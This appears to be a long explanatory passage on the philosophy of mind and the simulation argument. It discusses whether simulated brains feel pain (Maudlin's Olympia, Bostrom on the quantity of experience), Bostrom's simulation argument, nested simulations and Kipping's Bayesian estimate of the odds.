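A lookup table for a person would be enormous. At Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>8</sup> bits of sensory input per second, there are $2^{10^8}$ possible inputs in the first second alone, or about 1 followed by 30 million zeros. Somebody would also have to fill in the entries, and the obvious way to find out what the woman would do after each series of inputs is to run the simulation. So even if looking up her "ouch" involves no pain, running the simulations to fill in the table may have involved a great deal of it.

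The unfolded circuit is the hardest case to decide. It responds correctly to a single change in $y$, because the component for $y$ at step 2 affects the components after it. But to hold $y$ at 1, someone would have to fix a new component at every step, whereas in the recurrent machine they could fix one lasting part. Kanai and Ma conclude that the two have different internal organisation, so the unfolding argument shows only that they have the same inputs and outputs. They leave open whether the difference matters for consciousness.

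There is some reason to doubt that experience requires lasting parts. If the woman's pain required them, it might stop whenever the computer moved her neurons' values around in memory. If experience doesn't require lasting parts, the unfolded circuit is more likely to have experiences than its lack of feedback loops suggests.

### Olympia

Supporters of computational theories of consciousness can naturally say that a playback feels nothing because it couldn't have responded to a different input. Tim Maudlin thinks this answer gets them into trouble, because they must then explain why a response that never happened should make any difference to what someone feels now.

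Maudlin starts with a machine called Klara, which runs a program that is supposed to produce a conscious experience such as a toothache. Klara can be made of anything, but he imagines clockwork, with a row of water troughs for memory. A full trough stores a 1 and an empty one stores a 0. If we know which troughs the machine visits during the toothache and what it does to each, we can rearrange the troughs in the order of its visits. If it returns to a trough, we put a second one in the later position and join the two with a pipe, so that they always hold the same bit.

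A much simpler machine can make the same changes to the troughs as Klara, in the same order. A mechanical arm travels along the row from left to right, filling some troughs and emptying others, and it would do the same whatever the troughs contained. The arm only plays back a fixed sequence, so no one who thinks that minds arise from complex computation would say that it feels a toothache.

Maudlin then adds a float to each trough and chains each float to a spare copy of Klara, which is held still by a block of wood in its gears. If the water level in a trough ever differs from its level in the original run, the float moves and pulls out the block. That copy of Klara starts up in the right state and takes over, and the arm stops. Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. Whatever the troughs contain, Olympia does what Klara would do, so by the usual definition it is running Klara's program.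 But when the troughs contain the original data, no float moves and the copies of Klara stay still.

This creates a conflict between three claims:

1. Anything that runs the right program on the right data has the experience.
2. Nothing has an experience unless it carries out a non-trivial computation.
3. What someone experiences during a period depends only on the physical activity during that period.

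By the first claim, Olympia has a toothache. All the activity is in the arm, perhaps with a little in the floats, and removing the copies of Klara wouldn't change it. So by the third claim, the arm would have a toothache even without the copies. But the arm alone computes nothing interesting, so by the second claim it can't have a toothache.

Maudlin gives up the first claim. To show how hard it would be to give up the third, he imagines hanging a thin piece of metal between the gears of each spare Klara, where it touches nothing but would jam the gears if a float ever released them. Olympia would no longer respond correctly to other data, so she would no longer be running the program, and her toothache should vanish. Or the chains might slowly rust until any pull would snap them, and one day the toothache would stop although nothing in the moving parts had changed.

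He makes the same point about brains. Suppose researchers record every neuron in someone's brain during two periods, and the recordings match exactly. They would surely infer that the person had the same experience twice. But if a synapse that played no part in the recorded activity had been cut between the two periods, the brain's possible responses would be different. Someone who accepts the first claim would have to allow that the person might have been conscious the first time and not the second.

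Chalmers's answer to Putnam's stone doesn't help here, since it relies on how a system would respond to inputs it never receives, which Maudlin finds irrelevant. Klein, in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, notes that Maudlin doesn't need the claim that any complex object runs any program. Maudlin assumes that a requirement about other possible inputs can rule that out, and then asks what follows from that requirement.

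### Does Olympia compute?

Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, replies that Olympia isn't computing, because the input to a computation has to be an active cause of what the machine does. What Klara does depends on the water level, whereas Olympia's arm would fill the third trough whatever the level. This would also explain why playing back a simulation doesn't count as computing. The original run still counts, because the values at each step cause the values at the next.

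Maudlin could accept much of this. He says his argument doesn't count against a silicon brain, or even a hydraulic one, whose parts actively affect one another as neurons do. He argues against the more abstract view that a program is enough for experience even if the parts are connected only by what *would* have happened. So a functionalist can deny that Olympia is conscious and still think that the simulated woman is in pain, but must then explain her pain by how the computer's parts actively affect one another, not just by its program.

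Kanai and Ma take a similar line. They say that a part counts towards a system's organisation only if it helps to produce the system's current state. The register for $y$ qualifies because the toy machine reads and rewrites it at every step, whereas Olympia's idle machinery doesn't. (They give the arm as the idle part, but in Maudlin's story the arm is almost the only thing that moves. They must mean the copies of Klara.)

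The problem remains even if we remove the idle machinery. In the run of the toy machine above, $x$ and $u$ are never both 1 at the same step. Suppose the component that combines them is faulty and gives 1 instead of 0 when both are 1. The faulty machine has a different program, but on these inputs it goes through exactly the same states, and every part is as active as before. If the woman's simulated brain had a fault like this that was never triggered during her accident, would her arm still hurt?

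Kanai and Ma's definitions imply that the two toy machines are organised differently, because they respond differently to interference. If someone sets $y$ to 1 at step 2, the sound machine gives 001110 and the faulty one gives 001111. So experience could differ between two runs even if nobody interferes and the same things happen in both. A supporter could say that how a part is apt to respond belongs to what it is doing now. This is more plausible for a working component than for a distant piece of metal, but the supporter would still be giving up the claim that only actual activity matters.

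The philosopher Colin Klein tries to preserve that claim in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* (2008). He argues that a system computes when its parts' dispositions are triggered and their intrinsic properties change. It doesn't need extra structure to handle other inputs, so it can run a program on some inputs but not on others. On this view, the sound and faulty machines can carry out the same computation on the inputs 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, and neither the hidden fault nor cutting an unused synapse has to affect anyone's pain.

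In a single run, each component receives only a few of its possible inputs. We could remove its ability to respond to the others one at a time, with no clear place to stop, until we had something very like playback. If that still counts as computing, it is hard to deny that stones and walls compute too, and experience may turn up almost everywhere. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* uses the idea that unused responses can't matter to argue against computational theories of experience. Bartlett's *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience* (2012) argues that Klein's proposal doesn't save those theories from Maudlin's and Bishop's arguments.

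In the later paper *Olympia and Other O-Machines*, Klein accepts that Olympia computes but denies that she has the architecture of a Turing machine, the simple kind of computer Maudlin has in mind. He compares her to Alan Turing's "O-machines", which can get some answers from an outside source, or oracle, without working them out. He counts any device that merely reproduces a preset series of changes as an O-machine, even if it would have behaved like a Turing machine on other inputs. If so, Olympia isn't a fair test of theories about Turing machines. But this helps the case that the simulated woman has experiences only if experience depends on a computer's architecture as well as on which program it runs.

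### Three million years for a second of pain

A clerk could work out the whole accident with pencil and paper. Suppose he has a page for each of the woman's 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and updates one page per second. If he updates every page for each simulated millisecond, one second of her life takes him 10<sup>14</sup> seconds, or about three million years. He can ask her "Does it hurt?" by calculating how the sound would affect her ears. After a few million more years of calculation, he finds that her mouth is forming the word "yes".

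Some people would believe a computer that gave this answer but not the clerk's pages. They say that pencil marks mean something only to a reader, and that it would be magic if the right series of marks created a mind. They suspect that the computer seemed more convincing only because they had pictured glowing impulses racing along neurons. The computer's operations are scattered across a chip and look no more like a brain than the pages do. Nobody would believe a man's shadow if he used sign language to make it "claim" that it was conscious.

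The comparison with a shadow is unfair, because a shadow contains very little information about the man and doesn't compute anything, while the pages contain everything that determines what the woman does next. Neurotransmitters don't mean anything outside human minds either, so if marks can't produce experience because they are meaningless, it is unclear how molecules can.

A better objection is that pencil marks don't make anything happen. A high voltage on a wire forces the next logic gate to switch, but a mark on paper doesn't force the clerk to write the next one, and he could stop. No human being would keep going for three million years, which is a good reason to think that nobody will ever carry out the simulation this way. But if the clerk does follow the rules every time, it is less clear that his ability to stop matters to the woman's experience. We could also replace him with a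 robot that reads the marks and has no choice about what to write.

Slowness doesn't seem to be a good objection either. Maudlin considers a computer that goes through one cycle every thousand years and spends the other 999 in pieces. He finds it "exceedingly odd" that such a machine could be conscious, but he can't turn the oddness into an argument. If we could watch the clerk's work sped up until the woman talked at a normal pace, we would see only streams of paper splitting and joining too fast to follow. It might then seem less obvious that the woman had no experiences. The clerk shouldn't expect to share her pain, just as the man in the Chinese room shouldn't expect to understand Chinese.

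These replies show that someone who accepts the computer's answer has no good reason to reject the clerk's just because he is slow and uses paper. They don't show that either answer is true. A person who is more certain that the pages feel nothing than that the computer feels something can instead reject the claim that the computer feels anything. But that certainty is somewhat suspect, since it comes from experience with notebooks and not with 10<sup>11</sup> pages that all depend on one another.

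The clerk's work also makes it easy to see the difference between running a simulation and replaying it. While he follows the rules, what he writes on one page depends on what is written on others, but if his successor copies out the finished notebooks, each figure depends only on the one he is copying. A visitor would see a man writing the same figures in the same order in both cases.

### Is it one pain or two?

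The technician may not harm the woman any further by restarting the program, because the same program in the same states may produce only one experience, however many times it runs. In *Quantity of Experience*, Bostrom calls this view Unification. He defends the opposite view, Duplication, on which two brains in identical states have two separate experiences that feel exactly alike. His question is about the number of experiences, which is separate from the number of people.

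Part of Bostrom's argument is ethical. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain, so it would not be wrong on that account. The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, which he thinks quite likely. Every possible human brain state then almost certainly exists somewhere already, so nobody could ever cause any pain.

Unification would also make it harder to learn from observation. In an infinite universe where the background radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, a few unlucky observers will measure 3.1. We trust our reading of 2.7 because readings like it are far more common. But if identical experiences count only once, the wrong readings are about as numerous as the correct ones. Bostrom adds that, on this view, your experience might begin at 10:32 tonight, when your brain first enters a state that is new to the universe,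 and stop at 10:34, when it enters one that has occurred before.

These are strong reasons to treat a second run as a second pain. But they rest partly on what we would have to give up if we denied this, and Bostrom concedes that a supporter of Unification might find another way to avoid those consequences. Kanai and Ma also count two systems with the same organisation as two instances of the process, just as two similar brains aren't one person.

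Bostrom then asks when one experience becomes two. He imagines a computer made of copper wire that runs a simulated mind and its surroundings. We draw an imaginary plane along the middle of every wire, placed so that no current happens to cross it. We then slide a thin sheet of insulation into the plane and pull the two halves apart, which leaves two computers and two experiences. Drawing an imaginary plane can't have created a second experience, and moving apart two halves that are already insulated shouldn't either. Bostrom concludes that the second experience must have begun when we inserted the insulation.

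But the insulation blocks a current that wasn't flowing. It matters only because, before it was added, current could have bypassed an obstruction in one half of a wire by going through the other half. In this respect, it resembles the piece of metal between Klara's gears. If Maudlin is right that inert objects can't affect experience, sliding in the insulation can't have doubled the woman's pain, and Bostrom needs to find another point at which the second pain begins. Bostrom accepts that something like these unused possibilities helps to determine how many minds there are. He notes that Klein's dispositions give the same result, since each half of an insulated wire has its own disposition to conduct.

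### Shared and unreliable hardware

We could also split the wires a little at a time. If we duplicate single logic gates and merge their outputs immediately, Bostrom thinks no experience is duplicated, because one gate does too little to support an experience. As the duplicated stretches of circuit get longer, parts of the experience start to occur twice. For example, the woman might feel two throbs of pain but have only one view of the ball.

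A computer with unreliable parts is a stranger case. Each gate in a computer has a rule, such as that an AND gate should output 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Suppose each gate follows its rule with probability 0.99 and otherwise gives the wrong output. The chance of no mistakes in a million operations is $0.99^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 1 in 10<sup>4365</sup>. If the computer is lucky and still goes through every state of the woman's program correctly, does she feel the ball?

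With perfectly reliable gates she has the experience, assuming the right computation is enough. If the gates' outputs have nothing to do with their inputs, the machine isn't running her program, even if the outputs all happen to be right. Reliability can vary smoothly between these extremes, and Bostrom finds it implausible that her whole experience would disappear at some exact figure. He suggests that the *quantity* of experience falls instead. A run on unreliable gates that happened to produce the right outputs might contain 0.85 of a pain. The pain would be just as intense, and she would describe it in the same words, but there would be less of it, in the sense that two identical computers running her program contain more of it than one.

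He distinguishes this from a gate that has a sound core but sometimes breaks down. The computer has really run the program if none of its gates breaks down during the run, but has only mimicked it if some break down and happen to give the right answers anyway.

Bostrom admits that fractional minds are puzzling, and mentions the alternative that there is no definite answer to whether the program ran. Either way, how much the woman suffers depends on mistakes that the hardware could have made but didn't. A torturer could reduce the suffering in a particular run by using less reliable components that happened to make no mistakes, even though every voltage and every scream would be the same. Someone who finds that incredible can say that only what actually happens matters, so she suffers just as much in that run. But then they need another reason to deny that a machine with purely random gates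 produces the same suffering when it happens to pass through the same states.

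## Simulations inside simulations

A simulated person who can think could presumably build a computer and simulate other people on it, creating one simulated world inside another. Nick Bostrom allows for this in his 2003 argument that we may be living in a simulation. But his argument works only if simulated people have experiences. Searle and supporters of integrated information theory deny that an ordinary computer could give them experiences, and Seth doubts it.

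### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom calls a civilisation "posthuman" once it has most of the technology that the laws of physics allow. Such a civilisation could run *ancestor simulations*, each reproducing the whole mental history of humankind. If many civilisations ran many of these simulations, simulated people would greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, and we would have reason to think that we were simulated too.

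Bostrom assumes only that a computer would be conscious if it copied a human brain's processes in fine enough detail, a weak form of substrate independence that Searle would still reject.

The rest of the argument concerns computing power and arithmetic. Bostrom gives two estimates of what it takes to simulate a brain. Extrapolating from a piece of the retina that researchers have already replicated gives about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, while multiplying the number of synapses by how often they fire gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. He assumes that 100 billion people have lived for an average of 50 years, with about 30 million seconds in a year. At the higher figure, simulating all of their brains would take

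$$10^{11} \times 50 \times (3 \times 10^{7}) \times 10^{17} = 1.5 \times 10^{37}$$

operations. (Bostrom's own upper figure is 10<sup>36</sup>, which is about fifteen times too low, but he points out that an error of several orders of magnitude would hardly matter.) A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second. It could get through all of human history in fifteen millionths of a second. The surroundings would add to the cost, but Bostrom expects the brains to account for most of it.

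Let $p$ be the share of civilisations like ours that become posthuman, $N$ the average number of ancestor simulations that each posthuman civilisation runs, and $H$ the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it reaches that stage. For every $H$ unsimulated people there are then $pNH$ simulated ones, so the simulated share is

$$f = \frac{pNH}{pNH + H} = \frac{pN}{pN + 1}$$

Suppose $p = 0.01$ and $N = 1{,}000$. Out of every hundred civilisations, one becomes posthuman and runs a thousand simulations. That makes a thousand simulated histories and a hundred unsimulated ones, so about 91% of people are simulated.

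Bostrom thinks that a posthuman civilisation with any interest in ancestor simulations could run vastly more than a thousand. If so, $f$ is very close to 1 unless something makes $pN$ small, and at least one of these must be true:

1. Almost no civilisations like ours become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations want to run ancestor simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

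Bostrom gets from the third alternative to a conclusion about us by comparing being simulated to carrying a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If 91% of people carry it and you haven't been tested, you should be 91% confident that you carry it. Likewise, if 91% of people with experiences like ours are simulated, and nothing in your experience shows whether you are one of them, you should be 91% confident that you are.

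Bostrom doesn't claim that the third alternative is true. In 2003 he suggested dividing our confidence roughly evenly among the three. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives the idea that we are simulated a "substantial probability" but avoids naming a figure. Chalmers puts it at about 25%, according to Godfrey-Smith (2023).

### How many simulated people feel anything?

Bostrom's formula includes no term for simulated people who lack experience, because he assumes that they would all have it. Suppose instead that only a share $q$ of them have experiences like ours. The others don't belong in the count, because anyone who is wondering which group they are in, and feels something while wondering, can't be one of them. The simulated share of the people who remain is

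$$f_q = \frac{qpN}{qpN + 1}$$

With the same figures as before, $pN = 10$, and the results are very sensitive to $q$:

| Share of simulated people with experiences like ours ($q$) | Simulated share of everyone with such experiences |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 9% |
| 0 | 0% |

Even if functionalism is true, $q$ could be less than 1. Bostrom considers simulations that include only a few complete people and fill the rest of the world with "shadow-people", whom the computer simulates just well enough to fool the complete people. He isn't sure that shadow-people would take much less computation, or that anything could behave exactly like a person without being conscious. Simulators might also leave out parts of a complete person's life and supply false memories of them. A woman could then remember a cricket ball hitting her arm although nobody ever felt it. Bostrom mentions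 the "farfetched" possibility that all memories of suffering are false, but says that people can take it seriously only when they aren't suffering.

Doubt about strong AI is different from a low $q$. If strong AI is true of experience, $q$ is close to 1, and if the biological view is true, $q$ is 0. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that simulated people can feel should average the results for these two cases, which gives about 45%. Setting $q$ to 0.5 would instead give 83%. The difference grows with the number of simulations. With a million simulations per civilisation, $f_q$ would be 99% even if $q$ were 0.01, but if $q$ is 0, $f_q$ stays at 0 however many simulations there are.

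For this reason, Chalmers thinks the conclusion should include the possibility that simulated people can't be conscious. He uses the term "sim blocker" for anything that would stop simulated people from greatly outnumbering unsimulated people like us. Bostrom's conclusion mentions two sim blockers, extinction and lack of interest, but he rules out a third by assuming that simulated people can be conscious. In *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers calls this division fairly arbitrary. He would conclude that either we are simulated, or simulated people like us are impossible, or they are possible but unsimulated people like us will create few of them. He also points out that Bostrom's formula leaves out robots in the unsimulated world, which might have experiences like ours.

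Chalmers thinks we shouldn't dismiss the idea that we are simulated just because we doubt that simulated people can be conscious. In his reply to Godfrey-Smith, he supposes a 10% chance that conscious simulated people are possible and an independent 10% chance that unsimulated people will create many of them. That still leaves a 1% chance that most people like us are simulated, which he considers high enough to take seriously.

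Many researchers think the chance that such minds are possible is far higher than 10%. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 with expertise in areas such as digital minds, AI, philosophy and forecasting. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience and asked how likely it was that digital minds were possible in principle. The median answer was 90%, the mean was 86.4%, and the most common answer was 100%. Respondents rated brain simulations as the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience. Some supported their answers with a gradual replacement argument like Chalmers's, while doubters said that experience might require biological material or that computational functionalism was probably false.

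Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds plausible or important. Their question was also easier to say yes to than the one about the simulated woman, because a respondent could be certain that some computer could have some experience and still doubt that the simulated woman feels what a physical woman feels. The survey provides no direct evidence about whether we are simulated, because Caviola and Saad told respondents to ignore any minds created by simulators of our universe.

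### Computers inside computers

A *virtual machine* is a computer that exists only as a program on another computer, and it can run another virtual machine. A simulated civilisation could therefore run ancestor simulations on its own computers, and the people in those simulations could do the same. The unsimulated world is the base level, its simulations are level one, the simulations that level-one people run are level two, and so on.

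Bostrom thinks that if we ever ran ancestor simulations, we would have strong evidence against his first two alternatives and should conclude that we are simulated. We would then have to suspect that our simulators are simulated too. Some critics object that we know nothing about computers in the world above ours. Chalmers replies that if our world can support simulations, any world that contains ours can also support them.

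All the computing takes place at the base level. Suppose a computer needs 100 steps to simulate one step of another computer. If people at level one build a computer, each of its steps takes 100 steps at the base level, and each step of a computer at level two takes 10,000. The simulators can't easily avoid this computation by making up the details, because people can check a computer's results. Bostrom therefore thinks a simulation might have to model the computers inside it down to their individual logic elements, and that these computers might eventually take more computing power to simulate than people's brains.

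If the simulation requires too much computing power, the simulators could end it when its inhabitants are about to become posthuman, or limit how much computing the inhabitants do. In the FAQ, Bostrom says that most civilisations might then be simulated but never run simulations of their own, and that ending a simulated world wouldn't necessarily end the people in it.

If nobody intervenes, the number of worlds can grow quickly. Suppose every world runs ten simulations, down to level three, where too little computing power remains to simulate anyone.

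| Level | Number of worlds | Most computing power available to each, as a share of what the base level spends on simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | |
| One | 10 | 1/10 |
| Two | 100 | 1/100 |
| Three | 1,000 | 1/1,000 |
| Total | 1,111 | |

Only one of the 1,111 worlds is unsimulated, and 90% of them are at level three. The astronomer David Kipping uses a similar hierarchy in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020) and suggests that deeper worlds might be smaller or less detailed. But an accurate simulation of a human brain involves the same amount of brain activity at every level, so the simulators can't save much computation on each person without making the brain less accurate. They could simulate fewer people, or run the world more slowly without its inhabitants noticing. If they simplified the brains, though, the inhabitants' experiences might change or disappear.

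The physicist Sean Carroll thinks these numbers create a problem for the argument. If most observers live in worlds with too few resources to run simulations, we should expect to live in one too, yet the argument assumes that worlds like ours can run them. Kipping answers that people at the bottom level could still make very detailed simulations without sentient inhabitants, and might reasonably infer that simulations with sentient inhabitants were possible. Chalmers answers that we should compare ourselves only with beings whose experiences are like ours, and our experiences suggest that we live in a world rich in resources. He compares Carroll's reasoning to an argument that ants can't be conscious because, if they were, most conscious beings would be ants and we should expect to be ants.

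### A ball at level two

Suppose a woman at level one has a computer that simulates a village, where a level-two cricket ball hits a level-two man. He gets a bruise that his neighbours can see. The woman can watch the accident on her screen, but the ball can't bruise her. She would call that ball simulated and the one in her garden real. A programmer at the base level would say that both balls are simulated, and neither could bruise the programmer.

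In this use, "real" works rather like "local". People call a ball real if it belongs to the same world as they do and can hit them. Chalmers's view that digital objects are real fits this use, because the village has the same causal structure whether its computer is physical or simulated. A fictionalist would say that the ball exists in a story within a story. Either way, "unsimulated" also has an absolute meaning, since only the base level doesn't run on anybody's computer. Bostrom sees no point in saying that a simulated world isn't "really real", since it would be part of reality, along with the computer that runs it and the civilisation that built the computer.

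The woman can switch off the village, and the programmer can switch off both her and the village, but the man can't switch off the woman or the programmer. He can still affect people above him in a limited way. For example, the woman might wince when she sees the ball hit him.

If the man feels pain, it is true at every level that somebody is in pain, whereas his bruise is real to him but only a pattern in a computer to everyone above him. His pain gives the woman a reason not to hurt him. Bostrom adds the more self-interested reason that her own simulators might reward or punish her. Nobody can be certain of being at the base level, so he thinks even the people who are there may have this reason. It seems less important than the man's pain, and it would apply even if the man felt nothing.

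### Does depth make a difference?

If causal organisation determines experience, an accurate simulation at level two produces the same experience as one at level one. Let $f$ translate the states of the base-level computer into states of the woman's computer, and let $g$ translate the states of her computer into states of the man's brain. If the base-level computer goes from state $s$ to state $s'$ in the time that the man's brain takes to complete one step, his brain goes

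$$\text{from } g(f(s)) \text{ to } g(f(s'))$$

If the base-level computer really runs the woman's computer, and her computer really runs the man's brain program, then the base-level computer runs his brain program too. Adding levels doesn't change the computation, although rain at one level doesn't make anyone at another level wet.

This depends on every level preserving the organisation, and each level is another chance for the simulators to make mistakes or take shortcuts. The translation also becomes less direct. Beisbart's worry about stored programs applies twice, since one program updates the man's neurons and another runs the computer on which the first is stored. But someone who believes that the woman is conscious despite one intervening program would need a reason to think that a second program would prevent the man from being conscious.

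If experience depends on the hardware, the woman can't give the man experiences by buying a better computer. Suppose she accepts integrated information theory and builds a machine with a separate component for each of his neurons. Those components are themselves simulated, so the circuits at the base level may still be the same ordinary processors carrying out instructions one after another. Growing him a living brain wouldn't work either, because the tissue would be alive only within her simulated world. On the biological view, only people at the base level have experiences, so the woman has none herself. Integrated information theory has the same consequence if the base level uses ordinary computers. Engineers there might be able to build special hardware that gave the woman experiences, but the man's brain would still be a program on a simulated machine.

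A living brain in a tank would be at the base level, but a computer could feed it signals from the village two levels down. On the biological view, this brain could feel the ball, although nobody else in the village would feel anything.

### Experience as evidence that we are not simulated

If only unsimulated people have experiences, then anyone who has an experience can infer that they aren't simulated. Chalmers calls this kind of evidence a "nonsim sign". He says that if simulated people can't be conscious, our consciousness rules out our brains being simulated along with everything else. We could infer this without knowing anything about posthuman civilisations or planet-sized computers. However, we could still be living brains connected to a simulated world.

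The inference is valid, but it depends on the premise that simulated people can't be conscious. If they can be, we should expect to be conscious at any level. In the hierarchy above, philosophers in all 1,111 worlds might use the same argument to conclude that they are at the base level, and those in 1,110 worlds would be wrong. If the biological view is true, the mistaken philosophers aren't conscious, whereas if strong AI is true, they are conscious but wrong to assume that simulated people can't be.

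We can't settle the matter by studying brains either. A simulated neuroscientist could find that anaesthetics stop people from reporting experiences and that certain brain damage makes people blind. She might conclude that experience requires living tissue. But if she is conscious, the tissue that supports her own experience is simulated, so her evidence is compatible with simulated people being conscious.

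*Zombies in the Basement?* (Barta 2024) argues that our consciousness isn't evidence for or against our being simulated. Some hold that only unsimulated beings are conscious, and Barta compares this with the opposite view, that only simulated beings are. If the opposite view were true, our consciousness would prove that we *are* simulated, and the people at the base level would be zombies. This view sounds absurd because we seem to have carbon-based brains, but we might be silicon-based simulations of such brains. Barta also considers the view that consciousness arises only from the relation between a simulation and the world that runs it. Depending on the details of that view, we could infer from our consciousness that we were at level one, that we were at a deeper level, or nothing about our level.

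These possibilities cancel out only if they are about equally likely. Barta thinks they do cancel out, since we know only what it is like to be made of whatever we are made of. But the biological view has some independent support, such as Seth's argument that brains don't separate software from hardware. Barta gives no comparable reason to believe that computation produces experience only in simulated beings, and says that this view doesn't deserve much confidence. If it deserves less than the biological view, consciousness is still some evidence that we aren't simulated. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on how likely the biological view was to begin with.

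The physicist Don Page applies the same kind of reasoning to cosmology. Theories that predict posthuman civilisations may also predict enormous numbers of simulated observers, which makes it hard to explain why we are not simulated ourselves. Page (2007), in *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology*, considers substrate independence the weakest assumption behind this problem. If it is false, most simulated beings may not be conscious, and since we are, we probably aren't simulated. In Page's own theory, each possible experience has a mathematical operator that determines how much of that experience a given physical state produces. Substrate independence would require the operator to have the same value after certain changes to the physical system, and Page sees no reason why it should.

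Page compares believers in substrate independence to the cargo cults of the South Pacific. During the Second World War, islanders saw that aircraft brought cargo once there were airfields and control towers. They built their own, but no cargo came. Page thinks we know as little about what is sufficient for consciousness as the islanders knew about what brought cargo, so our guesses are likely to be wrong. The comparison fits a game character that says "ouch", because the islanders copied only what an airfield looked like. It fits a simulated person less well, because a brain simulation copies the causes of behaviour in detail. And if we know so little about consciousness, the guess that it requires neurons could be wrong too.

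### Panpsychism and the analogue brain

Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, give a more specific reason why simulated people might lack experiences like ours. They start from panpsychism, the view that experience, or something that can give rise to it, is a basic feature of matter like mass or charge. They also consider *panqualityism*, the view that qualities such as redness exist throughout the physical world and conscious beings can become aware of them. On both views, how an experience feels depends on what physical things are like in themselves, not just on how they affect one another.

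Micah Summers and Marcus Arvan argue that brains may be analogue. Neuroscientists once treated a nerve impulse as either present or absent, like a 1 or a 0, but the size of an impulse can matter too, and neurons can affect one another through continuously varying electric fields. Summers and Arvan explain the difference with a mercury thermometer. The mercury expands as the temperature rises, whereas a digital simulation only stores numbers that represent the expansion. If redness or pain is a physical magnitude in the brain, a digital computer might likewise only store numbers that represent it. Simulated people would then have no experiences, or incoherent ones.

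An analogue computer might do better, but existing ones vary only a few properties, such as voltage and frequency. Summers and Arvan suspect that the only way to include everything that matters would be to build an actual brain. If so, we could be in a simulation only as living brains in vats. They doubt that posthumans would give many such brains lives like ours, because people who enter virtual worlds usually want to be wizards or heroes, and our lives contain a lot of boredom and suffering. If you were a brain in a vat, the people around you might be unconscious simulations. In that case, the bowler who hit your arm with the ball would feel no guilt, and he would feel no pain if you hurt him in return.

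Summers and Arvan don't claim that panpsychism is true or that consciousness is definitely analogue, and they accept that discovering our world to be digital might undermine their argument. Panpsychism alone doesn't rule out conscious simulated people. If all matter has some basic form of experience, so does the matter in a computer, and the question is whether those basic experiences combine into a mind. A panpsychist could hold that they do wherever the matter has the right causal organisation. Özkural held a similar view, but expected a brain simulation's experience to have a different texture, not to be missing. Even if consciousness is analogue, it may still be possible to simulate, since a digital computer can follow a continuous quantity as closely as the noise in a brain allows. Summers and Arvan therefore also need to claim that experience depends on the continuous quantity itself.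 Arvan and Maley (2022), in *Panpsychism and AI Consciousness*, discuss what panpsychism implies for digital AI.

### Kipping's even odds

Elon Musk once said there was a one in a billion chance that we live in the base reality. Kipping objects that counting worlds to get such odds assumes that the simulations exist. He compares two hypotheses and gives each a probability of one half. On the *simulation hypothesis*, as he uses the term, civilisations create simulated worlds with conscious inhabitants. On the *physical hypothesis*, they never do, because they either can't or choose not to.

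If the physical hypothesis is true, we are certainly at the base level. If the simulation hypothesis is true and there are 1,111 worlds, our chance of being at the base level is 1 in 1,111. Averaging the two gives

$$P(\text{base}) = \frac{1}{2} \times 1 + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{1{,}111} \approx 0.5005$$

The probability that we are simulated is therefore just under 50%, and adding more simulated worlds can never raise it above 50%.

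Kipping also assumes that we haven't yet created any conscious simulations. He calls worlds that have created such simulations "parous" and worlds that haven't "nulliparous", after the medical terms for women who have and haven't given birth. Every world is nulliparous on the physical hypothesis, compared with 1,000 of the 1,111 worlds, or about 90%, on the simulation hypothesis. Our world being nulliparous therefore slightly favours the physical hypothesis, and the probability that we are simulated falls to about 47%.

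If we created conscious simulations tomorrow, the physical hypothesis would be false. Our world would be one of the 111 parous worlds (those that create simulations), of which 110 are simulated, so the probability that we are simulated would rise to about 99%. Kipping agrees with Bostrom about this.

The 50% limit comes from Kipping's starting assumption. If someone started with a probability of 80% for the simulation hypothesis, the same calculation without the evidence about our own world would put the chance that we are simulated at almost 80%. Kipping thinks even odds are already generous to the simulation hypothesis because it is much more complicated than the alternative. He also treats our existence as equally likely on both hypotheses. Some philosophers think that the existence of an observer is evidence for theories with more observers, which would favour the simulation hypothesis.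 Kipping's result is still close to Bostrom's view, since someone who divides their confidence evenly among Bostrom's three alternatives also concludes that we are probably not simulated.

Kipping's calculation should include doubts about simulated experience from the start. If simulated people can't feel anything, his physical hypothesis is true however many ancestor simulations anyone runs, because none of them has conscious inhabitants. These doubts also make the jump to 99% harder to achieve than it looks. If we ran an ancestor simulation, we would see simulated people talk about their bruises and wonder whether they were simulated, but we wouldn't see whether any of them felt anything. Someone who had doubted that simulated people could be conscious would therefore have little reason to conclude that we were simulated.
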